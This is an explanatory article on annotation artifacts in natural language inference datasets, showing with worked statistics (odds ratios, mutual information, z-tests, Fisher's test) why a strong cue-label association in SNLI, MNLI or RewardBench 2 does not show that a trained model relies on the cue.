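# Why a high odds ratio between a feature and a label does not show that a trained model uses the feature

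## Cues in natural language inference data, and what it means for a model to rely on one

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers train and test language models on large datasets of such pairs, each labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. These datasets contain cues, which are surface features of the input that are associated with a label, such as a word or the amount of word overlap between the two sentences. The best-known cues are negation words. Hypotheses that contain "no" or "never" are more likely than others to be labeled contradiction.

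Researchers often express the strength of the association between a cue and a label as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of the label when the cue is present with the odds when it is absent. An odds ratio describes only the dataset. The output of a model trained on that dataset may hardly change when a strongly associated cue appears.

### The task and its two main datasets

The Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) was the first NLI dataset large enough for neural networks to compete on the task. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 sentence pairs from about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw a photograph's caption but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely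 false.

| Label | Hypothesis | Why the label fits |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | The dogs may or may not be puppies, and there may or may not be a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | The same dogs cannot run and sit at once. |

The contradiction holds only if both sentences describe the same scene, since other dogs could be sitting on a couch elsewhere. Bowman and colleagues used captions partly because a worker who reads about a dog in a caption can assume that the new sentence should be about that dog.

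Captions are short and describe what is visible, which limits the kinds of inference SNLI can test. Williams, Nangia and Bowman therefore built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), with much the same method but more varied premises. Its roughly 433,000 pairs come from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, telephone conversations and travel guides. The training data and the "matched" test set cover the same five genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

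In both projects, four more people labelled the pairs reserved for testing, and the majority label became the official one. This label matched the original writer's intended label for 91.2% of the checked SNLI pairs and 92.6% of the checked MNLI pairs. Labelling mistakes therefore do not account for most of the cues. A hypothesis that contains "not" and is labelled a contradiction usually does contradict its premise, but "not" appears in too many of the contradictions.

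### Why the hypotheses reveal their labels

Each premise in SNLI and MNLI comes with three hypotheses, one for each label, so the premise alone doesn't help predict the label. The hypothesis can help, because the worker who wrote it knew the label beforehand. If many workers share habits for writing false sentences, those habits become cues to the label.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for these habits in the training sets of both corpora. For each word and label they calculated the pointwise mutual information:

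PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The value is zero when the word and the label occur together as often as they would by chance, and rises as they occur together more often. The researchers also added 100 to the raw counts, which keeps very rare words from dominating the ranking.

The top words for each label suggest how the workers wrote their sentences. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones: "dog" became "animal", "guitar" became "instrument", and exact numbers became "some" or "at least". For neutral sentences, they added a plausible detail that the premise left open, often an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", or a clause giving a cause or purpose. For contradictions, they used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also used words that aren't negations, such as "sleeping", which rules out almost any other activity, and "cat",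 presumably because many of the photos show dogs.

Some of these habits may come from the SNLI instructions. The example in the table above contains "animals" and "outdoors", omits the number of dogs and adds a purpose clause. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers.

A cue can be a single word or a property of the whole hypothesis, such as its length. In SNLI the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Workers also seem to have written some entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradicting ones. Even the most informative words are not very frequent. No single cue reveals most of the labels, and the workers evidently used many different shortcuts.

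Gururangan and colleagues tested how well the cues together predict the label by training a hypothesis-only model, an NLI classifier trained without the premises. They used fastText, a simple text classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On MNLI it labelled 53.9% of the matched set and 52.3% of the mismatched set correctly, compared with about 35% for the most frequent label.

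Stronger models have since improved on these 2018 results. In *Examining Single Sentence Label Leakage in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Saxon, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with RoBERTa-large, a far larger network already trained on a great deal of ordinary text. It scored 71.6% on SNLI and about 60% on both parts of MNLI from the hypothesis alone.

A high hypothesis-only score shows that the hypotheses contain cues, but not which ones. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) point out in their survey, *Beyond Leaderboards*, that a low score does not guarantee that the data is free of cues. The test can miss word overlap, for example, because measuring overlap requires the premise.

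Gururangan and colleagues also tested three of the leading NLI models of the time, which receive both sentences. They divided each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had not. One of the models, ESIM, scored 92.6% on the easy SNLI examples and 71.3% on the hard ones. On matched MNLI, it scored 86.2% and 59.3%. The other two models showed similar gaps. The researchers inferred that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts in the hypothesis".

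We would expect this gap if the models relied on cues, but it has other possible explanations. The easy and hard parts consist of different sentences, and the hard ones may be harder for reasons unrelated to any cue. Gururangan and colleagues note that the easy examples contain real inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal". A model that had properly learned this step would do well on those examples too. The split also pools every cue that fastText picked up, so it doesn't show how much of the gap, if any, is due to negation.

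### Four models and how they differ

Later results involve four kinds of model. The relevant differences between them are what input each model receives and what it learned before exposure to the NLI data.

FastText, introduced in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016), is the simplest model. It turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers), averages the vectors and passes the average to a linear classifier, so it has little information about word order. ESIM, described in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2016), is a neural network built for NLI. It reads each sentence in both directions, aligns each word of one sentence with the most relevant words of the other, and compares the aligned parts before choosing a label. It can start from ready-made word vectors, but it learns to combine and compare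 sentences entirely from the NLI pairs.

Researchers train BERT in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the network learns from unlabelled text by predicting hidden words. In the second, fine-tuning, researchers add one output layer for the task and continue training on labelled examples, here NLI pairs. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reached 86.7% on MNLI this way, 4.6 points above the previous best result. So a BERT model has already learned a good deal about language before it is fine-tuned on NLI data.

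RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained differently. *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* (2024) lists the changes: 160GB of text, more than ten times as much as for BERT; a new choice of hidden words each time a sentence is repeated; and no training to predict whether one sentence follows another. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), who made these changes, concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT was "significantly undertrained". The shared architecture and different pre-training make the two models useful to compare. If researchers fine-tune both on MNLI in the same way and one depends on a cue more than the other, the cue's odds ratio cannot explain the difference, because it is the same for both.

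Schlegel and colleagues insist on distinguishing an architecture from a particular trained model, since "BERT" can mean either. A weakness may belong to the architecture, in which case every model of that type will have it, or it may come from the data and disappear when the data change. Even with the architecture and the data fixed, training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines those choices, and runs with different seeds give different models. Strictly speaking, a claim about whether a model relies on a cue applies to a particular trained model.

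### What it means to rely on a cue

When somebody writes that a model "has picked up" the negation cue, the phrase may stand for any of four claims:

- the cue is associated with the label in the data;
- a model could learn the cue;
- the trained model's internal states encode the cue;
- the trained model's output depends on the cue.

PMI and odds ratios measure the association between a feature and a label, and calculating them doesn't require training a model. Whether a model could learn the cue depends on its input. A fastText classifier that receives only the hypothesis cannot learn that word overlap between the premise and hypothesis goes with entailment, however strong the association, but ESIM could learn this because it receives both sentences and aligns them.

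Hypothesis-only accuracy is good evidence that cues are learnable, since a classifier did learn them. But that classifier received only the hypothesis. A model that also receives the premise may predict the label better by comparing the two sentences, so it won't necessarily learn to rely on the same cues.

Internal states provide more direct evidence about a trained model. Saxon and colleagues took RoBERTa models they had fine-tuned on complete pairs, fed them only the hypotheses, and recorded the vector each model computed just before its final classification step. They sorted the vectors into 50 clusters. For SNLI, large regions of this space held mostly hypotheses with the same label, so the models' internal states contained information from the hypothesis that was correlated with the label. But the output for a complete pair might not change if a cue were removed, because the final step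 may give that information little weight or the premise may outweigh it.

Only the fourth claim, that the model relies on the cue, is about what the model does with it. Reliance here means the degree to which a given model's output changes because the cue is present. Assessing it requires asking what the model would output if the cue were absent and the correct label were unchanged.

The condition about the correct label matters because negation also carries meaning. One SNLI pair has the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" and the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The label is contradiction. Deleting "not" and fixing the grammar gives a hypothesis in which the woman is taking money for her sticks, which fits the premise. A good model should then change its answer, so the change would not be evidence that it relies on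 a shortcut. The hypothesis "A woman is giving all of her sticks away for free" also removes the negation word, but it still contradicts the premise. A model that works from the meaning should be about as confident of contradiction as before.

In symbols, let x be an example that contains the cue, x′ a version without the cue but with the same correct label, and p(y | x) the probability that the model gives to the associated label y. The model's reliance on the cue in this example is then:

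p(y | x) − p(y | x′)

If a model gave contradiction a probability of 95% with "not" and 80% without it, the difference would be 15 percentage points, but the model would choose contradiction both times and its accuracy would be the same. A model can therefore rely on a cue and still be right. Reliance can also vary between examples, so a claim about a model normally concerns an average over many pairs of original and rewritten examples. A single pair is weak evidence because any rewrite changes more than the cue.

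Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) make the same distinction in *UNMASK*, which presents a method for finding cues and testing whether models use them. They define the features associated with a label in the training data, then allow that a trained model may rely on only some of them. Their opening example is the word "never", which they say is associated with contradiction in MNLI at an odds ratio of 2.86. They point out that this figure does not show whether a BERT model trained on MNLI relies on the word.

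In the paper's tables, 2.86 is the odds ratio for a cue that counts as present whenever the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, including "never", "no", "not", "nothing" and contractions such as "don't" and "isn't". None of the ten cues in those tables is "never" by itself, and the odds ratio for that word alone could be higher or lower. The example is still a good one, because Ravuru and Srivastava calculated the figure from the text and labels of MNLI, without using the output of a BERT model.

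## Dataset statistics: what an odds ratio measures and what it leaves out

To calculate an odds ratio, researchers sort the examples in a dataset by whether they contain the cue and whether they carry the label of interest. For the label contradiction, the counts form a two-by-two table:

| | Contradiction | Entailment or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present | a | b |
| Cue absent | c | d |

The odds of contradiction are a/b among examples with the cue and c/d among examples without it. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

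OR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad / bc

An odds ratio of 1 means the cue and the label are unrelated in the data. The same table gives coverage, a/(a + c), which is the share of contradictions that contain the cue, and precision, a/(a + b), which is the share of examples with the cue that are contradictions.

An odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. In the MNLI sample that Ravuru and Srivastava used, about 53% of the hypotheses with one of the 21 negation words were contradictions. Their figures imply about 28% for the remaining hypotheses. Hypotheses with a negation word were therefore a little less than twice as likely to be contradictions, even though the odds ratio was 2.86.

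### An odds ratio of 10 from six examples

The highest odds ratio that Ravuru and Srivastava report for MNLI is 10.01, for a cue that is present when the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no". The cue has a precision of 0.83 and a coverage of 1.0%.

One pair with this cue concerns temples in Nepal. According to the premise, both Hindu and Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form, but all the stone towers in the Indian style are Hindu. According to the hypothesis, neither kind of temple may take the pagoda form, because no one knows how to build it. The label is contradiction because the sentences disagree about whether temples may take the pagoda form. "All" refers to the stone towers and "no" to people who can build pagodas, and the sentences would still disagree if both words were removed.

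Ravuru and Srivastava do not publish the counts behind the odds ratio of 10.01, but we can infer them with little doubt from their other figures. They calculated the ratio on 30% of a sample of 5,000 examples balanced across the three labels, which is about 1,500 examples, including about 500 contradictions. Coverage of 1.0% means that about 5 of those contradictions contain the cue, and precision of 0.83 means that 5 of the 6 examples with the cue are contradictions. The table below uses these reconstructed counts.

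| | Contradiction | Entailment or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 5 | 1 |
| Cue absent | about 495 | about 999 |

These counts give (5 × 999) / (1 × 495) = 10.1. With 503 contradictions and 998 other examples the result is exactly 10.01, so the real split was probably slightly uneven.

Six examples are very few. The usual approximate 95% interval for an odds ratio comes from its logarithm:

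ln(OR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

For the rare cue, the interval runs from about 1.2 to 87, mostly because cell b contains only one example. For the negation words, the same formula gives an interval of about 2.2 to 3.7. If one of the five contradictions with the rare cue had been a neutral pair, the cue's odds ratio would have been about 4.

A two-by-two table also cannot separate a cue from other cues that occur alongside it. "Never", "none" and "no" are all on the list of 21 negation words, so every example with the rare cue also contains the negation cue. About 53% of the examples with a negation word are contradictions. If the words in the premise made no difference, five or more of the six examples would still be contradictions about 14% of the time. It is therefore hard to tell from these six examples alone whether "all" or "every" in the premise adds anything to the negation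 in the hypothesis.

### How common the cue is

The odds ratio does not reflect how often a cue occurs. If the rare cue were ten times as common, with 50 contradictions and 10 other examples in the top row and the same bottom row, the odds ratio would be (50 × 999) / (10 × 495), which is still 10.1 because the factors of ten cancel.

Unlike an odds ratio, mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing whether the cue is present reduces uncertainty about the label. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats of information.

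The calculation first compares the label probabilities in each group of examples, those with the cue and those without it, with the probabilities in the whole sample:

D(group) = Σ p(label | group) × ln [ p(label | group) / p(label) ]

The sum runs over "contradiction", with an overall probability of 1/3, and "not contradiction", with 2/3. The mutual information is the average of the two D values, weighted by group size.

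For the rare cue, which is present in 6 of 1,500 examples:

- D(present) = 0.833 × ln(0.833/0.333) + 0.167 × ln(0.167/0.667) = 0.533
- D(absent) = about 0.00001
- mutual information = 0.004 × 0.533 + 0.996 × 0.00001 = 0.002 nats

For the negation words, coverage of 31.6% and precision of 0.53 imply about 158 contradictions and 140 other examples with the cue, and 342 and 860 without it:

- D(present) = 0.530 × ln(0.530/0.333) + 0.470 × ln(0.470/0.667) = 0.082
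- D(absent) = 0.285 × ln(0.285/0.333) + 0.715 × ln(0.715/0.667) = 0.0055
- mutual information = 0.199 × 0.082 + 0.801 × 0.0055 = 0.021 nats

When the rare cue occurs, it is more than six times as informative as a negation word. But it occurs only about one-fiftieth as often, so over the whole sample it provides about a tenth as much information. Without either cue, the uncertainty about whether an example is a contradiction is 0.64 nats. The negation words alone remove only about 3% of that uncertainty, and the rare cue alone removes about 0.3%.

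### Other measures of association

Researchers use several other statistics to find cues in text, and these can rank the same cues in opposite orders. The table gives three of them for the two cues, along with mutual information and the published odds ratios. All values except the odds ratios come from the reconstructed counts.

| Measure | "All" with "no" | Negation words |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 10.01 | 2.86 |
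| Pointwise mutual information | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Local mutual information | 0.003 | 0.049 |
| Mutual information | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| z-statistic | 2.6 | 7.2 |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Gururangan and colleagues used to rank words, compares how likely a label is when the cue is present with how likely it is overall. Like the odds ratio, it is biased towards rare cues. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Competency Problems* that a strict ranking by PMI would put words that occur only once at the top. Researchers avoid this with a minimum count or similar adjustment, but they have to choose the cutoff themselves.

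Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by the probability that the cue and the label occur together:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

Schuster, Shah and colleagues chose LMI in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) because p(l | w), the share of a phrase's occurrences that carry the label, favours rare phrases. They applied it to FEVER, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if evidence supports or refutes a claim. The top word pair for "refutes" was "did not", with 83% of its occurrences in refuted claims. It ranked above "yet to", at 90%, because it was more common. Frequency can also cause LMI to rank a weak cue highly. "To be" came eighth with only 50%, just ahead of "unable to" with 88%.

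If LMI and mutual information are both computed from counts of examples, the LMI of a cue and a label is one of the four terms that add up to their mutual information. Very rare phrases can still cause problems, and *AmbiFC* (2021), which applies LMI to another fact-checking dataset, includes only word pairs that occur more than 50 times.

Gardner and colleagues replaced such cutoffs with a significance test. Let p̂ be the share of a word's n occurrences that carry the label, and p₀ the share that chance alone would give, which is 1/3 for a balanced dataset with three labels:

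z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

They tested about 28,000 words from SNLI at a significance level of 0.01. To allow for the number of tests, they divided that level by 28,000 (the Bonferroni correction), which puts the threshold at a z of about 5. The negation words would pass with a z of 7.2 and the rare cue would fail with 2.6, though the formula is only approximate when n is as small as 6.

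The z-statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, n. With a hundred times as much data and the same proportions, both z-statistics would be ten times as large, and the rare cue would easily pass the significance threshold, at 26. The odds ratio, PMI, LMI and mutual information would not change. A high z is therefore strong evidence that an association exists, but the association can be slight. Gardner and colleagues found that the words with the highest z in SNLI include "to" and "for", which are associated with neutral, and "there" and "near", which are associated with entailment.

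### How writers' habits become associations

Gardner and colleagues, who regard every association between a single word and a label as spurious, also modelled how such associations get into a dataset. In their model, two labels are equally likely and a word is unrelated to either. A person draws an example at random and keeps it unless it contains the word and has the "wrong" label, in which case the person rejects it with probability r and draws again.

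Among the examples with the word, all those with the favoured label survive, and a share 1 − r of the others do. The favoured label's share in the finished dataset is then:

p(label | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 50% when r = 0 and 67% when r = 0.5, and it approaches 100% as r approaches 1. The labels of examples without the word stay evenly split, so the odds ratio in this model is 1 / (1 − r). The same formula holds with three labels if the person rejects the two unfavoured labels equally often. Under this model, an odds ratio of 2.86 corresponds to people discarding about 65% of the negated sentences that were not contradictions. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a rough description of the result, not as a claim about how anybody writes sentences.

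If people keep the same habits, a larger dataset only brings the estimate closer to the biased value. In a very large dataset, almost any habit becomes statistically significant. For example, a rejection rate of 10% moves the favoured label's share from 50% to 52.6%. Few people would notice that shift, but it would cross the significance threshold for a test of 28,000 words once the word had occurred roughly 9,000 times.

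Datasets built differently can have weaker cues. In FEVER, workers altered claims to make false ones. A BERT model that Schuster and colleagues trained on the claims alone reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always choosing one label. The claims in *AmbiFC* come from questions people asked because they wanted the answers. There, a claim-only BERT classifier reached 62.2% across three labels, compared with 60.5% for always choosing the most frequent label. The datasets differ in other ways, but FEVER's larger gain over the baseline is what we would expect if the writing task produced many of the cues.

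### How UNMASK searches for cues

The measures above need a list of candidate cues. Single words are easy to list, but combinations such as "all" in one sentence and "no" in the other are not. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model, GPT-4o, propose candidates. They gave it MNLI examples in batches of 40, without labels, and it returned up to five surface patterns per batch, each with a line of code to check for it. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, reviewed the code, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty lines. After removing duplicates and failures, the researchers kept 172 of the 625 patterns.

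The odds ratio depends on how the code detects the cue. For the rare cue, the code matches only exact lowercase words, so a hypothesis that begins with "No" or ends with "never" and a full stop does not count.

Ravuru and Srivastava then divided their 5,000 examples into a discovery part (70%) and a validation part (30%). In the discovery part, they tested each pattern against each of the three labels, for a total of 516 tests. They used Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts because it does not rely on a large-sample approximation.

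The test treats the totals as fixed. In the reconstructed table, 500 of the 1,500 examples are contradictions and 6 contain the cue. If the cue had nothing to do with the label, those six would be a random draw from the 1,500. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance that exactly five of them are contradictions is:

C(500, 5) × C(1000, 1) / C(1500, 6) ≈ 0.016

The chance that all six are contradictions is about 0.001. Together, before rounding, these give a p value of about 0.018.

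With 516 tests, a cutoff of 0.05 would accept about 26 pairs by chance even if no pattern were associated with any label. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th one with 0.05 × k / 516, and accepts every pair up to the last one that falls below its limit. The correction is meant to keep false positives to no more than 5% of the accepted pairs on average. In the MNLI run, the largest p value to pass was 0.00399, which implies that about 40 pairs or more were accepted.

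A pair also needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and at least five examples with the pattern. The researchers then repeated the test on the validation part. They list 0.018 as the rare cue's corrected p value, but the reconstructed table gives 0.018 without any correction. They probably corrected only the discovery results, as their description of the method suggests. Since 0.018 would have failed the cutoff of 0.00399, the rare cue must have had stronger support in the discovery part than in the six validation examples.

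An association that also appears in held-out data is less likely to be due to chance, but it can still reflect workers' habits, because the held-out and training data come from the same dataset. In FEVER, for example, Schuster and colleagues found that "did not" went with the label "refutes" 83% of the time in the training data and 90% of the time in the development data.

To choose the final cues, Ravuru and Srivastava first removed any with coverage above 90% or precision below 0.35. They scored the rest by an equally weighted average of coverage, precision and the logarithm of the odds ratio, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then grouped cues that tend to occur together and kept the ten best. The rare cue came first with 0.615, and the negation words came eighth with 0.394. They acknowledge that this score cannot show whether a model has learned a rare cue. In their later editing tests,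 BERT and RoBERTa both met the criteria for using the negation words, but neither did for the rare cue.

### Why none of these statistics describes a model

All of these statistics are calculated from the four counts in the table, and none of the formulas includes a model's output. A larger sample or a stricter correction gives a better estimate of the association in the data, but it does not show whether a trained model uses the feature.

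Gardner and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment on models. They gave single words to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. Each word appeared once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise. For each label, they compared 50 words with a high z and 50 with a low z. The high-z words raised the model's average probability for their label more than the low-z words did, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. With RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, a far smaller NLI dataset, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points.

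These 2021 results suggest that a model often learns associations in the data. But the results are averages over 50 words, and some of those words may have had no effect. A one-word input is also very different from an ordinary NLI pair, and Gardner and colleagues caution that the model may treat the same words differently in context.

### Odds ratios up to 161 with no model

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied their search to a dataset outside NLI, the reward-model benchmark *RewardBench 2*, but did not test any model on it. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to pick its best answer. The benchmark (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six categories. In five of the categories, each prompt comes with one "chosen" answer and three "rejected" ones, and a good reward model should give the chosen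 answer the highest score.

The largest odds ratio, 161, is in the safety category. The cue is a prompt about personal information together with an answer that contains a refusal phrase. Its precision is 1.00, meaning that every answer with the cue was chosen, so cell b is zero and the plain formula would divide by zero. Statisticians often add 0.5 to each cell in such cases. With that correction, 22 chosen answers with the cue and no rejected ones would give 161 if the researchers again used 30% of the data, though this too is a reconstruction.

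The high figure is unsurprising given how Malik and colleagues built the category. Each of its 450 prompts has one answer that declines the request and three that comply. The correct answer is the one that declines, and people who decline a request tend to say sorry. Apologetic words have an odds ratio of 25.5 in the same category. A reward model that prefers these answers may be relying on the apology, or it may be detecting that the request is harmful.

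In the mathematics category, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" has an odds ratio of 22.7 in favour of the chosen answer. Malik and colleagues chose the answers for their correctness and checked every example by hand. The answers come from many language models, and perhaps one that was often right also used this phrase often. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore go too far when they write that the category "rewards a didactic opener over correctness".

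Precision also has to be compared with the base rate. In the category that tests whether an answer stays on topic, 82% of the answers longer than 300 words are rejected, but so are three quarters of all the answers in the category. The 82% and the odds ratio of 6.39 together imply that only about 42% of the shorter answers are rejected, and this lower rate accounts for much of the odds ratio.

Ravuru and Srivastava describe several of these findings as known reward model biases that their method recovered. Other research has found that some reward models favour long answers or particular formatting, so their interpretation is reasonable. But RewardBench 2 is a test set, and an association in it is not evidence that the same association was in a reward model's training data. Malik and colleagues scored more than 100 reward models on the benchmark, but Ravuru and Srivastava's analysis includes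 none of those scores.

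## Theory: when a good predictor ignores a predictive cue

An odds ratio describes a marginal association. It compares examples that contain the cue with examples that do not, whatever else they contain. A model receives the whole input, so a cue can improve its predictions only if there is also a conditional association, meaning that the cue still goes with the label among examples that are otherwise alike. Let y be the label, c the presence of the cue, and s the content of the two sentences, that is, what each one claims:

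- marginal association: p(y | c) ≠ p(y)
- conditional association: p(y | c, s) ≠ p(y | s)

Either can exist without the other.

### When the content fixes the label

Take 1,000 pairs, half of them contradictions, in which the cue occurs in 10% of the contradictions and 1% of the other pairs:

| | Contradiction | Not contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 50 | 5 |
| Cue absent | 450 | 495 |

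The odds ratio is (50 × 495) / (5 × 450) = 11. Suppose a pair is a contradiction exactly when its two sentences cannot both be true. Then all 500 pairs that meet this condition are contradictions, both the 50 with the cue and the 450 without it, and none of the other 500 pairs are. Anyone who has understood the sentences already knows the label, so the cue adds nothing, even if the odds ratio were 11,000.

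Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, call a feature that determines the label in this way a perfect stable feature. One of their examples is classifying celebrity photographs by hair colour, where the hair in the picture determines the label regardless of what else tends to appear with it. The best possible predictor, which gives each label its true probability for each input, then depends only on the stable feature. It remains the best predictor on new data in which the cue occurs with the opposite label.

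NLI only approximates this case. In the SNLI pairs that Bowman and colleagues had validated, the majority label differed from the writer's label in 6.8% of pairs, and another 2.0% had no majority label. Careful readers would probably disagree about some of these pairs. If writers used "not" mainly when asked for a false sentence, a negation word in a borderline pair would help predict its label in the dataset. Even an ideal predictor of the dataset's labels might therefore give negation words a little weight.

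### What a cue adds to imperfect evidence

Real models misread some sentences, so a cue can still help them. How much it helps follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of contradiction = prior odds × [p(evidence | contradiction) / p(evidence | not)] × [p(cue | contradiction) / p(cue | not)]

Here "evidence" means the model's prediction from the content. We assume that contradictions and other pairs are equally common, so the prior odds are 1, and that the cue is ten times as likely in contradictions as in other pairs, as in the table above. We also assume that, among pairs with the same label, the cue is unrelated to the model's mistakes about the content.

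If the content evidence is right 90% of the time and points to "not contradiction", the odds of contradiction are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. The cue multiplies the odds by ten, making them 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%. If the evidence is right 99.9% of the time, the odds start at 1 to 999, and the same cue raises them to 10 to 999, a probability of only about 1%.

| Content evidence | Contradiction, before the cue | Contradiction, with the cue | Average saving in log loss |
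|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 91% | 0.022 nats |
| Right 90% of the time | 10% | 53% | 0.009 nats |
| Right 99.9% of the time | 0.1% | 1% | 0.0001 nats |
| Always right | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In all but the first row, the two probabilities are for pairs in which the evidence points to "not contradiction". The last column covers all pairs, with and without the cue. Training usually minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct label. For a model that gets the content right 99.9% of the time, using the cue can reduce log loss by only about a two-hundredth as much as it can for a model with no other information. The benefit of using the cue therefore shrinks as a model gets better at reading content, even though the odds ratio is 11 in every row.

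The cue affects the model's answer over a narrower range of content-evidence accuracy than it affects the probabilities. It changes the best guess from "not contradiction" to "contradiction" only if the content evidence is right less than 10/11 (about 91%) of the time. Above that level, a model could make full use of the cue without the cue ever changing its answer.

The negation words in MNLI are a weaker cue than this invented one. In the counts reconstructed from Ravuru and Srivastava's figures, they occur in 31.6% of contradictions and 14% of other pairs, a ratio of about 2.3. Under the same assumptions, a negation word would raise the probability of contradiction from 10% to about 20%, or from 0.1% to about 0.2%. It would change the best guess only if the content evidence were right less than about 69% of the time.

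The weakest assumption is probably that the cue is unrelated to the model's mistakes, because negated sentences may well be harder to interpret. Suppose the model misreads 30% of the contradictions that contain the invented cue, but still misreads 10% of the other pairs that contain it. When the cue is present and the evidence points to "not contradiction", the odds of contradiction are then 10 × 0.3/0.9, and its probability is 77% instead of 53%. If the model instead recognised every contradiction that contained the cue, the probability would be zero. A cue's usefulness depends on how well the model handles the sentences that contain it, and the model's overall accuracy is only a rough guide to that.

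This calculation offers one possible explanation for a difference between BERT and RoBERTa. If RoBERTa's longer pre-training helps it interpret the sentences more accurately, the negation cue would improve its predictions less than BERT's, even though both learn from the same MNLI pairs. The calculation shows that such a difference would make sense, but it is not evidence that either model behaves this way.

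### Why training may still favour the cue

Training may not produce the best predictor. Puli and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input contains the label itself (the stable feature), a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and many random noise features. The shortcut's values are B times as large as the stable feature's.

A classifier could reach zero training error with the stable feature alone. But when the classes can be separated perfectly, gradient descent on log loss moves towards the max-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that classifies every training example correctly by at least a fixed margin. Because the shortcut's values are large, a small weight on it can classify most examples. The classifier can memorise the remaining examples, in which the shortcut points the wrong way, from their noise. If B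 is large enough and there are few enough exceptions and enough noise columns, this combination needs smaller weights overall than any classifier that depends more on the stable feature.

In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, 300 input columns and B = 10, the trained classifier labeled every training example correctly. Its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label in only 10% of examples.

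The proof concerns linear models, not BERT, but similar results exist for neural networks. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that deep networks relied on features differently from the statistically optimal classifier. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a small network learns a very strongly correlated cue first even when the optimal classifier ignores it. A model may therefore use a cue it does not need, so the absence of a conditional association does not prove that the model ignores the cue.

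### A cue with an odds ratio of 1 that a perfect model needs

The reverse inference, from a weak association to a model that does not use the feature, also fails. Consider a dataset made up of these four pairs, all equally common:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The shop is open. | The shop is open. | Entailment |
| The shop is open. | The shop is not open. | Contradiction |
| The shop is not open. | The shop is open. | Contradiction |
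| The shop is not open. | The shop is not open. | Entailment |

The label is contradiction if exactly one of the two sentences contains "not" (an exclusive-or rule). Half of the pairs with a negated hypothesis are contradictions, and so are half of the pairs without one. The odds ratio between a negated hypothesis and contradiction is therefore 1, and the same holds for a negated premise. Mutual information and the z-statistic are zero for both. Yet a model needs both negations to do better than chance, and with both it can label every pair correctly.

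The association appears only when someone tests the combination "exactly one sentence is negated" as a feature. A search for cues can therefore miss an informative feature because no candidate combines the right words.

A perfect model must interpret "not" to do the task in this dataset, but it does not rely on the word as a shortcut. If the second pair's hypothesis were changed to "The shop is closed", it would still contradict the premise, but without the word "not". A perfect model would give contradiction the same probability as before, so its reliance on the cue would be zero.

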